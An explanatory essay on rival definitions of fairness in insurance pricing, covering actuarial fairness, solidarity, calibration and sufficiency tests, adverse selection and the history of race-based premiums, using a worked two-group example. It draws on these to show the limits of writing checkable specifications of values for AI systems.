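# Competing definitions of fairness in insurance and the limits of specifying values for AI

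## How insurance is priced and what it means to specify a value

In insurance, many people each pay a fixed sum, the premium, and an insurer uses the money to cover losses that only some of them will suffer. Some customers are more likely to suffer a loss, or likely to suffer a bigger one, so the insurer has to decide whether to charge different premiums and how much they should differ. Insurers, regulators, courts and civil rights groups have argued over that decision for more than a century. Some hold that people should each pay for their own risk, some that everyone insured should share the cost, and some that a price must not work as a stand-in for race, sex or a similar trait.

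Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) face a related problem. They write instructions for their systems that contain words such as "fair", and they or an outside auditor then need a way to tell whether a system has complied. Insurance is useful for studying how far such a word can be turned into a rule. The dispute is old, so people have had time to try many definitions, and the quantities are sums of money. Legislatures, regulators and professional bodies have also written down their definitions, often in a single sentence, so anyone can check which prices on a list meet a given definition. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC) is the association of US state insurance regulators. According to NAIC's *Price Optimization White Paper* (2015), almost all states have a law under which rates for personal insurance may not be "inadequate, excessive or unfairly discriminatory".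 Most of the argument is about the phrase "unfairly discriminatory".

### Premiums, expected losses and pooling

A householder with a 1 in 100 chance of a fire next year that would cost 40,000 to repair has an expected loss of 400, which is the cost multiplied by its probability. The actual loss will be either nothing or 40,000. If 10,000 householders in the same position each pay 400 into a common fund, and one fire does not make another more likely, about 100 of them will claim and the fund's 4 million will roughly cover the repairs. In about 95 years out of 100 there will be between 80 and 120 claims, which puts the cost per member between 320 and 480. With a million members, the range shrinks to between 392 and 408. Pooling therefore lets an insurer predict the group's cost quite well, even though nobody can predict any one member's loss.

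Real customers differ, so an insurer uses facts about each one, such as age, address and type of car, to predict the average claims of people who share those facts. *Mitigating Discrimination in Insurance with Wasserstein Barycenters* gives the usual formal definition of this average, under the name "pure premium".

In that 2023 paper, Y is the total annual loss on a policy and X stands for the facts about the policyholder. The pure premium for a person with facts x is E[Y | X = x], the average of Y among people with those facts.

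An expected loss in this sense depends on which facts the insurer uses. A chapter of *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025), written with Michele Loi, describes an insurer who asks clients only for their age and so prices each one as a typical person born that year. An insurer who asked only for sex would price a man from the same group as a typical man and get a different figure. Both figures can be correct averages. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. In practice, it means that nobody can check a single premium against the "true" risk of the person who pays it, because an insurer can observe a person's claims but never their risk.

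Insurers charge customers more than the expected loss. The Casualty Actuarial Society is a professional body for property and liability actuaries, the specialists who estimate insurance costs. Its *Statement of Principles Regarding Property and Casualty Insurance Ratemaking* (1988) adds the expense of settling claims, agents' commissions, administration, taxes and a provision for profit. The NAIC separates the rate, an estimate of all these costs, from the price, in which managers also take account of marketing and competition. Arguments about fairness usually leave out expenses and profit, but the gap between rate and price has itself been disputed. Some insurers use statistical models of customer behaviour to charge more to people who are unlikely to shop around, a practice the industry calls price optimization, so two drivers with the same expected loss can pay different amounts.

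### Risk classes, adverse selection and protected attributes

An insurer can't estimate a person's costs from that person's history alone, so it sorts customers into risk classes and charges everyone in a class according to the class average. The Actuarial Standards Board's *Actuarial Standard of Practice No. 12* (2005), the US professional standard on this sorting, describes a tension between making classes large enough to give reliable averages and grouping people with similar expected costs. Dividing a class makes the members of each new class more alike but leaves less data about them.

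An insurer could avoid the sorting by charging everyone the same, but adverse selection often prevents this. Low-risk people leave a pool when its price exceeds what cover is worth to them. Suppose there are equal numbers of customers with expected losses of 100, 200 and 300, and all will pay up to 20 percent more than their own expected loss for the security of cover. The insurer charges the average cost, which is 200. The lowest-risk customers will pay only 120, so they leave. The average cost of the remaining customers is 250, but the middle group will pay only 240, so they leave too. The insurer is left with only the highest-risk customers and charges them 300. The open textbook *Loss Data Analytics* (2018) calls this the adverse selection spiral, or death spiral.

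How far the spiral runs depends on how much people value security and whether they are free to leave. Nobody would have left if the first group had been willing to pay double its expected loss, and a compulsory scheme prevents people from leaving at all. The spiral is a real danger in voluntary markets. The Actuarial Standards Board cites the nineteenth-century assessment societies, which failed after selling life insurance at rates that ignored age. Competition adds to the pressure to classify customers. *The Fairness of Machine Learning in Insurance* (Barry and Charpentier, 2022) explains that an insurer that divides its customers more finely can attract the best risks from its rivals, who then lose money unless they do the same. An insurer may therefore classify customers without holding any view about what they deserve to pay.

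Law or morality restricts treating people differently based on certain traits, such as race or sex, even where those traits would predict costs. These traits are called protected attributes. The Wyoming statute *Rating Standards; Methods* (2019) allows insurers to classify risks in any way except by race, color, creed or national origin. The list omits sex and age, and other legislatures have different lists. Such a ban also doesn't settle how to treat a permitted fact, such as an address, that is correlated with a forbidden one.

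### Insurance as a machine learning problem

A machine learning system learns from past cases to predict an outcome from known facts, which researchers call features. In *Insights From Insurance for Fair Machine Learning*, Fröhlich and Williamson (2023) point out that an insurer does much the same, and they match each part of one process to a part of the other.

| Symbol | In machine learning | In insurance |
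|---|---|---|
| X | features | facts about the policyholder |
| Y | outcome | accident or claim |
| Ŷ | prediction | premium |
| S | sensitive feature | protected attribute |

The match is very close for the first two rows, and E[Y | X = x] is the quantity that many prediction models are built to estimate. The third row needs more care because the insurer decides the premium and does not have to set it equal to the predicted loss. Baumann and Loi use separate symbols for the prediction and the premium, which is useful here because people who agree on every expected loss in a table can still disagree about every price.

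Baumann and Loi see a further difference between insurance and the cases that dominate research on fair machine learning. Much of that research concerns yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to release a prisoner on parole, where the fact that would justify the decision, such as whether the prisoner reoffends, may become known later. In insurance, they argue, the risk that the insurer took on justifies the premium, and that risk stays hidden, so a year without a crash does not show that a driver's premium was too high.

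Computer scientists have recently proved that several attractive definitions of fairness cannot all hold at once. Fröhlich and Williamson find these theorems less surprising in light of the much older conflict in insurance between charging people according to their risk and sharing that risk among them.

### Specifications and checkable constraints

A specification is a written statement of what a system must do, precise enough that people can use it to build or judge the system. "Charge fair prices" is too vague to be a specification. The most useful clauses in a specification are checkable constraints, which are conditions that someone can find met or violated by following a stated procedure, without making a new value judgement.

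In its advice on choosing risk characteristics, the Actuarial Standards Board says that "blindness" is not an objective category, but "vision corrected to no better than 20/100" is. An optician can check the second with an eye chart. But the usual threshold for legal blindness in the United States is 20/200, a more severe impairment, so the precise phrase includes people whom the legal term excludes. Somebody had to choose the 20/100 threshold, and testing people's vision does not show whether it was a good choice.

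Insurance rules mix the two kinds of language, sometimes within a few lines. Minnesota Statutes' *Rate Standards* (2015) include a presumption that a market lacks reasonable competition if fewer than five insurers write more than 75 percent of the premiums, which can be checked with arithmetic alone. Otherwise, the state's insurance commissioner has to weigh "all relevant tests", with no procedure for weighing them. In a draft rule on workers' compensation, the Oregon Division of Financial Regulation (2025) would presume unfair discrimination where an insurer files two or more schedules of rates with no clear rule for choosing between them. An official can check most of that from the paperwork. The next paragraph would also treat premiums as unfair if their differences "fail to reasonably reflect" differences in expected losses and expenses, so the official has to decide what is reasonable.

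Writing a good specification and getting a system to meet it are separate problems. *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (2026) makes this distinction for AI. A model specification describes how developers intend a model to behave, but the deployed model may behave differently. The specification may also prescribe incompatible behaviour before anyone trains a model on it. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) adds that written principles move the problem of alignment (getting AI systems to act as people want) into the specification itself. Insurance mainly illustrates the problem of writing a good specification, because people will still dispute whether a price list is fair even when a computer follows it perfectly.

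### Necessary tests, sufficient tests and full reductions

A proposed definition of fairness can do more or less work depending on what follows from passing or failing it.

A price list that fails a necessary test of fairness is unfair, but one that passes may still be unfair in some other way. Two of the NAIC's model laws, which states can adopt as templates, contain such a test. They count a difference between two prices as unfair discrimination if, within practical limits, it does not "reflect equitably" the difference in the customers' expected losses and expenses. The laws do not define prices that do reflect those differences as fair.

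If a test of fairness is sufficient, any price that passes it is fair, though a price that fails may be fair too. Principle 4 of the Casualty Actuarial Society has this form, since it holds that a rate is not unfairly discriminatory "if it is an actuarially sound estimate" of the future costs of covering an individual. Under a literal reading of the principle, a rate based on race would count as fair wherever race helped to predict cost, but Wyoming's statute forbids such a rate. Anyone who thinks the Wyoming ban is a matter of fairness must therefore deny that Principle 4 is a sufficient test of it.

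People easily mistake a sufficient test of fairness for a necessary one. In December 2020 the society withdrew its principles because it thought they duplicated later standards, and in May 2021 it reinstated them for US use after regulators and consumer advocates objected. Insurance Journal (2021) reported that one advocate, J. Robert Hunter, feared the withdrawal would indirectly allow price optimization. Hunter said advocates had used the principles for decades in disputes over insurers' rates, and he singled out the one that ties rates to costs. But to show that a price is unfair because it departs from cost, advocates need a necessary test, and Principle 4 provides only a sufficient one. Under Principle 4, a rate is fair if it is a sound estimate of costs, but other rates may be fair too. Advocates have a stronger case under Principle 1, which defines a rate as an estimate of expected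 future costs.

A full reduction is a test that is both necessary and sufficient, so it classifies every price list as fair or unfair. Together, the NAIC's wording and the society's come close to such a test, under which prices are fair when their differences match differences in expected cost and unfair when they do not. Minnesota's statute has a necessary test much like the NAIC's, but it also provides that rates are not unfairly discriminatory if they attempt to spread risk broadly among the members of a group policy. A single price for a whole workforce could fail the first provision and pass the second. The sensible reading is that the second provision is an exception to the first. On that reading, matching prices to costs is not necessary for fairness, at least in group policies.

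A full reduction can be correct without being checkable. "A price is fair if and only if a perfectly just person would approve of it" may well be true, but no auditor could use it. *On the Ethics of Building AI in a Responsible Manner* (2020) contains a formal counterpart, the "alignment verifier", a function that takes a sequence of events and returns 1 if it is aligned with human interests and 0 if it is not. This definition specifies what a complete test would output, but not how to compute it. Fröhlich and Williamson doubt that fairness has such a test. In their view, fairness cannot be reduced to a mathematical issue, because people also have to reason about social context and who is responsible for what.

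### An example with two groups

A small invented market lets us compare the rival definitions on the same numbers. An insurer covers 2,000 people, half in group A and half in group B. Group membership is a protected attribute. The only other fact the insurer knows about each person is whether they live in a city or in the country, and the law allows it to use that.

| | Urban members | Expected loss per urban member | Rural members | Expected loss per rural member |
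|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 800 | 600 | 200 | 400 |
| Group B | 200 | 400 | 800 | 200 |

The total expected cost is 800,000, or 400 per person. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that the estimates are accurate, that the insurer has no expenses or profits, and that everyone stays insured at any price discussed here.

The table doesn't show why members of group A cost more than members of group B who live in the same kind of place. They might drive more, live near worse roads, or pay more for repairs because of past discrimination. Some people will want to know the reason before they call any price fair, and others will think it makes no difference. The problem is to find a fair price list for an insurer that has to collect 800,000 from these four kinds of customer and may charge them one price, two prices or four.

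## Actuarial fairness: paying for one's own risk

An insurer that priced the four kinds of customer in the example by their expected losses would charge urban members of group A 600, rural members of group B 200, and the other two kinds 400 each. Supporters of these prices appeal to actuarial fairness, the principle that each person's premium, before expenses and profit, should equal their expected loss. Economists use almost the same words as a technical description, without implying that other prices wrong anyone.

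### Arrow's definition

The economist Kenneth Arrow's 1963 paper *Uncertainty and the Welfare Economics of Medical Care* describes an insurer that offers cover "on an actuarially fair basis". If a person's medical costs vary by chance around an average of m, the insurer charges m and pays whatever the costs turn out to be. Arrow assumed that most people dislike risk, because an extra dollar matters less to them the more they already have. Such people prefer a certain cost of m to a gamble that costs m on average, so they gain by buying the policy. They would still gain if the insurer charged slightly more than m, though Arrow calls such a policy "actuarially unfair".

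"Unfair" here means only that the price exceeds the expected cost of claims, as it must if the insurer is to cover expenses such as salaries. Arrow reports that in 1958 expenses took up 51.6 percent of the premiums on individual health policies in the United States. Buyers therefore paid about twice what was left for claims, though buying may still have been the right choice for many of them.

Arrow wrote that groups with more illness "should pay higher premiums", but he based this on the total benefit to society, not on what anyone deserves. He also noted that a health plan that charges everyone the same, whatever happens to them, insures its members against becoming bad risks. Life insurers do something similar when they sell a policy whose premium does not rise with age. In the example, a person who does not yet know which of the four kinds of customer they will be has an expected loss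 of 400, so a flat price of 400 would be actuarially fair to them in Arrow's sense. Arrow's definition therefore supports different price lists depending on when the insurer fixes the price and what anyone knows by then.

### Life insurance rates based on race

People made the moral claim long before Arrow defined the term. Prudential began selling small life insurance policies to American workers in 1875 and at first offered Black and white applicants the same terms. *Race(d) Futures* (Katzenstein, 2020) reports that insurers then examined their own records and found higher death rates among Black customers. In 1881 Prudential cut benefits for Black adults by a third, which raised the price of each dollar of cover by half. It also raised the weekly premium for Black infants from three cents to five. Its competitor Metropolitan reduced benefits for Black customers the same year.

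In 1884 Julius Chappelle, the only Black member of the Massachusetts legislature's lower house, introduced a bill against these practices. It passed, and the law banned "any distinction or discrimination" between Black and white customers in life insurance premiums. Seven more states had similar laws by 1895.

In 1887, John Tarbox, the insurance commissioner of Massachusetts, defended actuarial fairness as a moral principle, 76 years before Arrow's paper. He objected that the law forbade "a proper distinction". He wrote that equal rates would be right if Black and white people lived equally long on average, but that because they did not, equal rates were unjust to the longer-lived group, who had to bear "a disproportionate part of the common burden".

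Accounts of the campaigners' reply differ. *The Long History of Algorithmic Fairness* (Ochigame, 2020) follows the historian Dan Bouk, who writes that Chappelle's side answered the death statistics by pointing to Black Americans' prospects of future equality. Katzenstein finds that the campaigners accepted that people should pay according to their risk, but denied that race had any bearing on it. That was effective rhetoric, but it left them without an argument if death rates did differ by race. Slavery and continuing discrimination gave every reason to expect that they would. Under Tarbox's principle, the people harmed by that history would then pay higher premiums because of its effects on their health.

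The laws were hard to make effective. In 1896 Frederick Hoffman, with Prudential's support, published a book on the higher mortality of Black Americans, which he attributed to innate traits. *The Fairness of Machine Learning in Insurance* recounts that Hoffman argued equal rates would be statistically inequitable, so insurers could comply with the law only by refusing to insure Black customers. A rule about prices did not help people whom no company would insure. According to *Equally Insured?* (Heen, 2010), some of the best-known American life insurers did not settle lawsuits over race-based rates and benefits until the 2000s.

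### The insurers' campaign of the 1970s

The phrase "actuarial fairness" reached the general public in the 1970s. Civil rights and feminist groups were attacking the way insurers classified people, and insurers responded with advertisements and campaigns promoting the idea that each person should pay for their own risk. Ochigame reports that insurers presented fairness as a technical matter that the activists could not understand. By the early 1980s, the industry had defeated efforts to pass a federal law requiring insurers to charge men and women the same.

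Ito argues in *Supposedly 'fair' algorithms can perpetuate discrimination* that the activists lost because they disputed the insurers' statistics and classifications instead of the principle behind them. Feminists argued, for example, that women cost motor insurers less because they drove fewer miles, so insurers should price by mileage and not by sex. In arguing this way, they accepted that prices should follow risk. But that concession may not fully explain the defeat, because the Massachusetts campaigners also made it and won.

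 Disputing the figures can work while legislators doubt them, and it stops working once the figures hold up.

### The moral argument

Defenders of actuarial fairness usually trace it to Aristotle's principle of equal treatment. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Like cases should be treated alike.
2. Two insurance customers are alike when their risks are equal.
3. Therefore, premiums should follow risk.

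Few people object to treating like cases alike. In 1909 the Kansas insurance regulator defined a rating as "not unfairly discriminatory" if it treated similar people in the same way. But Baumann and Loi (2023) point out in *Fairness and Risk* that a single price for everyone meets this requirement, since people with equal risks then pay equal premiums. To rule out the flat price, a defender of actuarial fairness must add that unlike cases should be treated differently.

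Even that addition does not lead to the list of 600, 400, 400 and 200. Suppose the insurer charges urban members of A 500, rural members of B 300 and everyone else 400. It still collects 800,000, people with equal risks pay the same, and people with higher risks pay more. Setting premiums equal to expected losses requires a further premise about exchange. Baumann and Loi propose that in a fair trade, each side should receive something of similar value. An insurer that takes on an expected loss of 600 should then receive 600. This is plausible if insurance is a series of separate trades between a company and its customers. People who see insurance as a group sharing its losses have no reason to judge each member's contribution that way.

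### Responsibility for risk

The premise that customers are alike when their risks are equal also needs support, because they could instead be compared by their needs, their incomes or how carefully they behave. A common defence is that people are responsible for their own risks, but this fits a driver who speeds much better than a person with an inherited disease.

Fröhlich and Williamson show how much insurers' practice has depended on social attitudes. Smokers were known in the 1960s to die much younger, but life insurers did not commonly charge them more until the 1980s, when smoking had become less acceptable. Health insurers, by contrast, denied cover to many people with HIV and defended this as actuarially fair. The philosopher Norman Daniels suspected that hostility to gay people and drug users played a part.

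Insurers cannot settle such cases just by asking which risks people can control, because control comes in degrees and exercising it can require sacrifice. A family can move away from an earthquake zone, but moving would cost some families much of what they own. A smoker with a genetic disposition to addiction can quit, but with more difficulty than other smokers. Fröhlich and Williamson conclude that the relevant question is which actions we may justifiably demand of people, which insurers cannot answer from claims data.

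Insurers can also help create the risks they measure. American insurers once drew red lines on maps around districts, many of them Black neighbourhoods, that they considered too risky to insure. Ito describes a presidential panel's finding in 1968 that this set off a cycle in which residents without insurance could not get loans to repair or improve their buildings. A resident who later paid a premium based on the state of the neighbourhood was partly paying for the insurers' earlier decisions.

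Responsibility does not even favour the best-estimate list, which uses all the known facts. Someone who holds people responsible for where they live, but not for their group, would charge only for the difference between city and country. That difference is 200 within each group, so the prices would be 500 and 300. Baumann and Loi accept that a principle of responsibility would sometimes require low-risk people to subsidise others. They set this aside by limiting their argument to private insurance in which nobody expects such subsidies.

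### The reference class problem

An insurer's estimate of a person's risk depends on which group it averages over. For a rural member of group A, for example, the average loss is 400 among rural members of that group, 240 among all rural people, 560 among all members of group A, and 400 among everyone. The phrase "one's own risk" suggests that each person has a single risk, but there is no mathematical reason to call any one of these averages the person's own.

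Even if the insurer uses every fact it has, a member's "own risk" depends on what the insurer decided to ask. If it began to record mileage, it might find that half of the 200 rural members of A have an expected loss of 500 and the other half 300. Before that, both halves were paying 400 as "their own risk."

*The Fairness of Machine Learning in Insurance* describes the ideal behind this reply, a variable Θ that would capture a person's risk perfectly. Variance, a measure of spread, then splits into two parts:

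Var[Y] = E[Var[Y | Θ]] + Var[E[Y | Θ]]

The first term is the spread of losses among people with the same Θ, which the insurer carries. The second is the spread of expected losses, which customers carry by paying different premiums. In the example, the variance of premiums is 0 at the flat price, 25,600 if the insurer prices by place alone, and 32,000 if it also uses the group. Each useful new fact moves some of the uncertainty from the insurer to the customers. If the facts predicted losses exactly, customers would pay for their own losses and there would be no insurance.

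Nobody knows Θ, and philosophers and statisticians disagree about whether a single person has a true probability of loss. Baumann and Loi treat each person's risk as well defined but impossible to measure. Fröhlich and Williamson think the idea of a true individual risk has no sound basis, and quote the legal scholar Kenneth Abraham: "No one has a true expected loss".

### Selection, incentives and the benefit of cover

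Some defences of risk-based prices do not depend on what people deserve. Adverse selection, for example, is a good reason for an insurer in a competitive market not to charge everyone the same price, but a much weaker reason where the law requires everyone to buy insurance.

Risk-based prices can also encourage people to reduce their risk. A driver who pays by the mile, for example, has a reason to drive less. This benefit is limited to factors that people can change, so basing premiums on age does not make anyone a safer driver.

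A less familiar defence is egalitarian and compares how much people benefit from cover instead of how much they pay. Suppose each of the 2,000 customers would pay 250 more than their expected loss for the security of being insured. An urban member of A would then pay up to 850, and a rural member of B up to 450. At the flat price of 400, the urban customer gains 450 and the rural customer gains 50. At the best-estimate prices, everyone gains 250. The total gain is 500,000 either way, but risk-based prices divide it equally.

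The result can hold even when customers value security differently. For any two customers, risk-based prices make the gains more equal unless the higher-risk customer values security less than the other does, by more than half the difference in their expected losses. That would be unusual, since people who face larger losses generally pay more for protection.

The argument's weak point is that it counts only the gains from the insurance contract. Before anyone buys insurance, the urban member of A faces an expected loss 400 larger than the rural member of B does. The flat price removes that disadvantage, while the best-estimate price leaves it in place. Defenders can answer that governments should compensate people for bad luck through taxes and benefits, and that insurers should not have to. Where governments do not do so, the disadvantage remains under the best-estimate price. The argument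 also assumes that customers' risks are settled before they buy insurance. If they could buy it before knowing which kind of customer they would be, as in Arrow's longer view, the flat price would give everyone the same expected gain.

### Baumann and Loi's test for groups

Since nobody can check a premium against an individual's true risk, Baumann and Loi propose checking groups. Their criterion is called sufficiency, a term from statistics that has nothing to do with sufficient tests of fairness. Among people who pay the same premium, average losses should be the same in each protected group. With D for the premium and S for the group, the condition is:

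E[Y | D = d, S = A] = E[Y | D = d, S = B]

Baumann and Loi defend it with an analogy. If men and women both pay 800 dollars a year but men's expected claims are twice as large, the insurer is like a baker who sells men twice as much bread as women for the same money.

The analogy depends on treating the expected payout as the thing the customer buys. Bread leaves a customer better off, but a larger expected payout is matched by an equally large increase in expected loss. If a man in this example crashes more often than a woman and the insurer pays for the repairs, those extra payments do not make him richer than her. Someone who thinks insurance should give people equal protection for equal money could accept the arrangement that Baumann and Loi condemn.

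The test is still useful for finding mistakes. Baumann and Loi tried it on 678,013 French motor policies, using the car's age as a stand-in for a protected attribute. They built a model that predicted claims from facts such as the driver's age and region, but left out the car's age. Under this model, owners of cars less than ten years old systematically paid too much relative to their claims. When they added the car's age, this disadvantage disappeared and the predictions became slightly more accurate. If the groups had been men and women, the same fix would have meant pricing by sex, which European Union law forbids.

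Passing a fairness test is weaker evidence than failing one. Suppose the insurer in the example prices by place alone and charges all urban members 560, although their average loss is 600 in group A and 400 in group B. If every claim costs 12,000, a test on one year's data would detect the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level only about one time in five. Baumann and Loi warn that failing to find a difference does not show that none exists.

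### Price lists that pass the calibration test

A related test, calibration, requires the average loss among people who pay the same price to equal that price. Given enough data, an auditor can check this from premiums and claims alone. Calibration is the closest that actuarial fairness comes to a checkable constraint, so the number of price lists that pass it matters.

The table applies both tests to five lists. The "unaware" prices are expected losses computed without using the group.

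| Price list | A, urban | A, rural | B, urban | B, rural | Calibrated? | Meets sufficiency? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-estimate | 600 | 400 | 400 | 200 | yes | yes |
| Unaware | 560 | 240 | 560 | 240 | yes | no |
| Flat | 400 | 400 | 400 | 400 | yes | no |
| By group alone | 560 | 560 | 240 | 240 | yes | yes |
| Halfway from flat to best-estimate | 500 | 400 | 400 | 300 | no | yes |

The flat price is calibrated because the average loss of everyone who pays 400 is 400. The unaware list is also calibrated because it charges urban members 560 and rural members 240, which are their average losses. The insurer can merge the four kinds of customer into classes however it likes and charge each class its average loss, which produces ten different calibrated lists. One of them charges only by group, so if the groups were races, an insurer could pass the calibration test with prices based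 only on race.

Also requiring sufficiency reduces the ten lists to four. All four charge members of A and B different prices even when they live in the same kind of place, so a law against pricing by group would forbid all of them. Sufficiency without calibration is weaker still. An insurer could meet it by charging everyone in A 700 and everyone in B 100, because sufficiency only compares members of A and B who pay the same price, and here there are none.

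Fröhlich and Williamson define calibration relative to a chosen set of classes, within each of which average premiums must match average losses. If the only class is the whole population, the insurer only has to collect enough to cover all claims, and can charge everyone the same price. With finer classes, prices move closer to individual risk. Once the classes are fixed, exactly one calibrated list of prices charges everybody in a class the same. The moral decision is therefore how to choose the classes, which calibration leaves open. Baumann and Loi agree that their own test can't determine which groups to use, and that the choice has to come from society's moral concerns and the needs of insurers.

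Fröhlich and Williamson add that ordinary prediction models are calibrated almost automatically, because developers train them to minimise error. A calibrated price can also perpetuate past injustice, since it matches people's losses whatever caused them. Calibration is therefore poor evidence that a price list is fair.

Failing the test is not good evidence of unfairness either. The halfway list fails because urban members of A pay 500 and cost 600. An insurer that moved from the flat price to the halfway list, to ease the burden on low-risk customers, would go from passing to failing, then pass again if it moved the rest of the way to the best-estimate list. Someone who finds both the flat price and the best-estimate list acceptable would need a separate reason to object to the halfway list.

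## Solidarity: sharing the cost of unequal risks

At the flat price of 400, rural members of group B together pay 160,000 more than they are expected to cost, and urban members of group A pay 160,000 less. Supporters of solidarity approve of this transfer because they believe people with different risks should share costs, with those at low risk subsidising those at high risk.

The simplest way to do so is community rating, which means charging everyone in a pool the same premium. *Premium Justice* uses the term more loosely, for a legal ban on varying premiums by characteristics such as sex, credit score or existing illness. Under such a ban, insurers can still vary premiums by anything the law does not list.

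### Chance, risk and income solidarity

In all insurance, even among people with equal risks, those who escape a loss help pay for those who suffer one. Baumann calls this chance solidarity and notes that private insurance usually provides no other kind. Risk solidarity subsidises people with high expected losses, and income solidarity subsidises people with low incomes. The flat price of 400 provides risk solidarity but not income solidarity, since it takes 2 percent of an income of 20,000 and 0.2 percent of an income of 200,000.

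In *Rate Making and Society's Sense of Fairness*, De Wit and Van Eeghen measure solidarity by the variance of the losses that customers share through the insurer. As in the formula with Θ, they divide this variance into a part due to chance (chance solidarity) and a part due to differences in true risk (risk solidarity).

Since no insurer knows anyone's true risk, customers share the cost of some differences in risk without realizing it. De Wit and Van Eeghen call this unknown-risk solidarity. It shrinks whenever an insurer starts using a new fact that predicts losses, such as mileage.

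De Wit and Van Eeghen were responding to the complaint that finer pricing eventually makes everyone pay their own claims. The example suggests that pricing is still far from that point. If every claim costs 12,000, the variance of a customer's losses is 4.64 million, and differences between the four kinds of customer account for only 32,000 of it. An insurer that charged best-estimate prices would still spread more than 99 percent of the variance. But customers notice their premiums, and a difference of 400 a year matters to them even though it accounts for little of the variance.

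Variance would also make a poor target for a regulator. Some social insurance premiums have nothing to do with risk. De Wit and Van Eeghen mention Dutch women who had to contribute to a widow's pension they could never receive. For such schemes, they measure solidarity by the average squared gap between claims and premiums. By that measure, charging 600 to rural members of B and 200 to urban members of A would count as more solidarity than the flat price, although low-cost customers would pay three times as much as high-cost ones.

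### Shared ignorance and social insurance

The French historian of insurance François Ewald gave an influential account of how equal contributions came to seem fair. As Fröhlich and Williamson summarise it, nineteenth-century liberals assumed that an accident was somebody's fault. Courts looked for the person to blame, and the unlucky relied on charity. Between about 1870 and 1910, accidents at work increased sharply, and their total number became predictable even though nobody could predict which workers would be hurt. Ewald's *The Birth of Solidarity* describes how workers and employers, in conflict over these accidents, turned commercial insurance into social insurance guaranteed by the state. Because everyone was equally ignorant of who would be injured, equal contributions seemed fair.

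This explains why people accepted equal contributions, but it does not favour solidarity over actuarial fairness. When nothing is known that distinguishes customers, they all have the same expected loss, so a flat price satisfies both principles. The principles conflict only once someone can tell the customers apart. *Insurance, Big Data and Changing Conceptions of Fairness* (2020) traces this change through the twentieth-century proceedings of the Casualty Actuarial Society, where fairness slowly came to mean matching premiums to individual risks.

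Anyone who still wants equal contributions after that needs an argument that doesn't depend on people actually being ignorant of their risks. One option is the philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", a thought experiment in which people choose rules without knowing their own position in society. Herzog (2025), in *Will big data lift the veil of ignorance?*, imagines a health insurer that demands a large payment from a dental patient because the patient's "dental health behavior" scores 6 out of 10. Even after data has revealed the score, the patient or anyone else can still ask which rule they would have chosen before seeing it. A customer with a low expected loss may answer that they never made that hypothetical choice and shouldn't have to pay for it.

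### The argument for solidarity and three hard cases

A more direct argument starts from bad luck:

1. People should share the cost of misfortunes that nobody could reasonably have expected the victims to avoid.
2. A high risk of loss is often a misfortune of this kind.
3. Therefore, an insurance pool should share the cost of such risks and not charge it to the people who bear them.

Donahue and Barocas (2021), in *Better Together?*, give the example of a driver who can afford only an old car, which is more likely to be written off in an accident. The argument for solidarity has a gap, because its first premise is about people in general and its conclusion is about an insurance pool, so taxpayers could share the driver's costs instead. The conclusion also covers only risks that people could not reasonably have avoided, so it does not support charging everyone the same price whatever their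 risks.

Inherited illness fits the premises best. Fröhlich and Williamson report that some countries tightly restrict insurers' use of genetic information, and that campaigns have appealed to the idea that "we are all carriers of genes". But a child who catches a disabling infection has no more control over it than over their genes, so the argument gives no reason to protect genetic information more strongly than other medical information.

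Dangerous hobbies are a harder case. Suppose mountain climbing adds 300 to a person's expected medical costs. The climber chose the risk, so by this argument an insurer may add that amount to the premium. De Wit and Van Eeghen think most people would still share the costs of people whose chosen way of life harms their health, although discounts for non-smokers go against this. They consider it justified to limit solidarity to risks people are not responsible for, and suggest safety rules, such as compulsory motorcycle helmets, as an alternative. They also mention people whose dangerous work is vital to the economy. A lifeboat volunteer chooses danger as freely as a climber does, but few people would want the volunteer to pay a surcharge. So it matters who benefits from a risk as well as whether the person chose it.

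Two households in a flood zone can face the same risk but have different claims to help. One family inherited its house, and another bought the house next door for 50,000 less than a similar one on higher ground because buyers knew about the floods. The discount has already compensated the second family, so a subsidised premium would compensate it again. *That's Not Fair* (Chalkias, 2025) adds that owners may do less to protect their homes if they can rely on subsidised insurance. Both houses have the same risk on an insurer's flood map, so the insurer cannot use the map to tell which family deserves a subsidy.

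### How a flat price can unravel

A flat price can set off the adverse selection spiral even if it is fair. Suppose every customer in the example would pay less than 133 a year above their expected loss for the security of being insured. Rural members of B would then pay less than 333 for cover, so they leave when the price is 400. Their departure raises the price, and the customers with an expected loss of 400 leave too.

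| Who remains | People | Expected cost | Flat price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2,000 | 800,000 | 400 |
| Everyone except rural B | 1,200 | 640,000 | 533 |
| Urban A only | 800 | 480,000 | 600 |

Urban members of A end up paying 600, just as they would have at the best-estimate price. The flat price no longer helps them, and 1,200 other people have no insurance.

That outcome assumes that customers who leave go without cover. If a rival offers the same policy to rural members of B for 200 and to the middle group for 400, everyone stays insured and prices end up matching the best-estimate list. The subsidy disappears in both cases. Preventing people from going uninsured does not stop them from moving to a cheaper insurer.

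Risk aversion helps only with the first problem. If security is worth 250 a year to everyone, nobody would rather go uninsured than pay 400. *Fairness and Equality in Insurance Classification* (Thiery and Van Schoubroeck, 2006) notes scepticism about adverse selection in markets where demand responds little to price, and Donahue and Barocas note evidence that adverse selection has been less serious than the theory suggests. But even very cautious customers will leave for a rival that charges half as much for the same cover.

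A government can make insurance compulsory and require every insurer to charge the same price. Wilkie, in *Mutuality and solidarity*, calls comprehensiveness and compulsion essential features of solidarity. Insurers charging the same price can still compete for the customers who cost least to insure. De Wit and Van Eeghen warn that insurers may refuse or "forget" applications from unwanted groups and aim their marketing at low-risk people.

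### Risk equalisation between insurers

Suppose one insurer in the example covers all the urban customers, another covers all the rural ones, and both charge 400. Each collects 400,000. The urban insurer expects claims of 560,000 and the rural insurer expects 240,000. If they are allowed to adjust their prices, they will charge 560 and 240. Each insurer still charges all its customers the same price, but what customers pay now depends on where they live.

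Dutch health insurers faced this problem with age. De Wit and Van Eeghen report that the companies did not use age in their prices, but some attracted older customers than others, and premiums came to differ so much between companies that age had in effect returned as a pricing factor. Larger reserves were not a lasting solution, because losses from having costlier customers, unlike losses from chance, do not shrink relative to premiums as an insurer grows.

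The industry was therefore discussing transfers of premium income between companies, an early form of risk equalisation. In the example, the rural insurer would pay the urban insurer 160,000, and both could keep charging 400.

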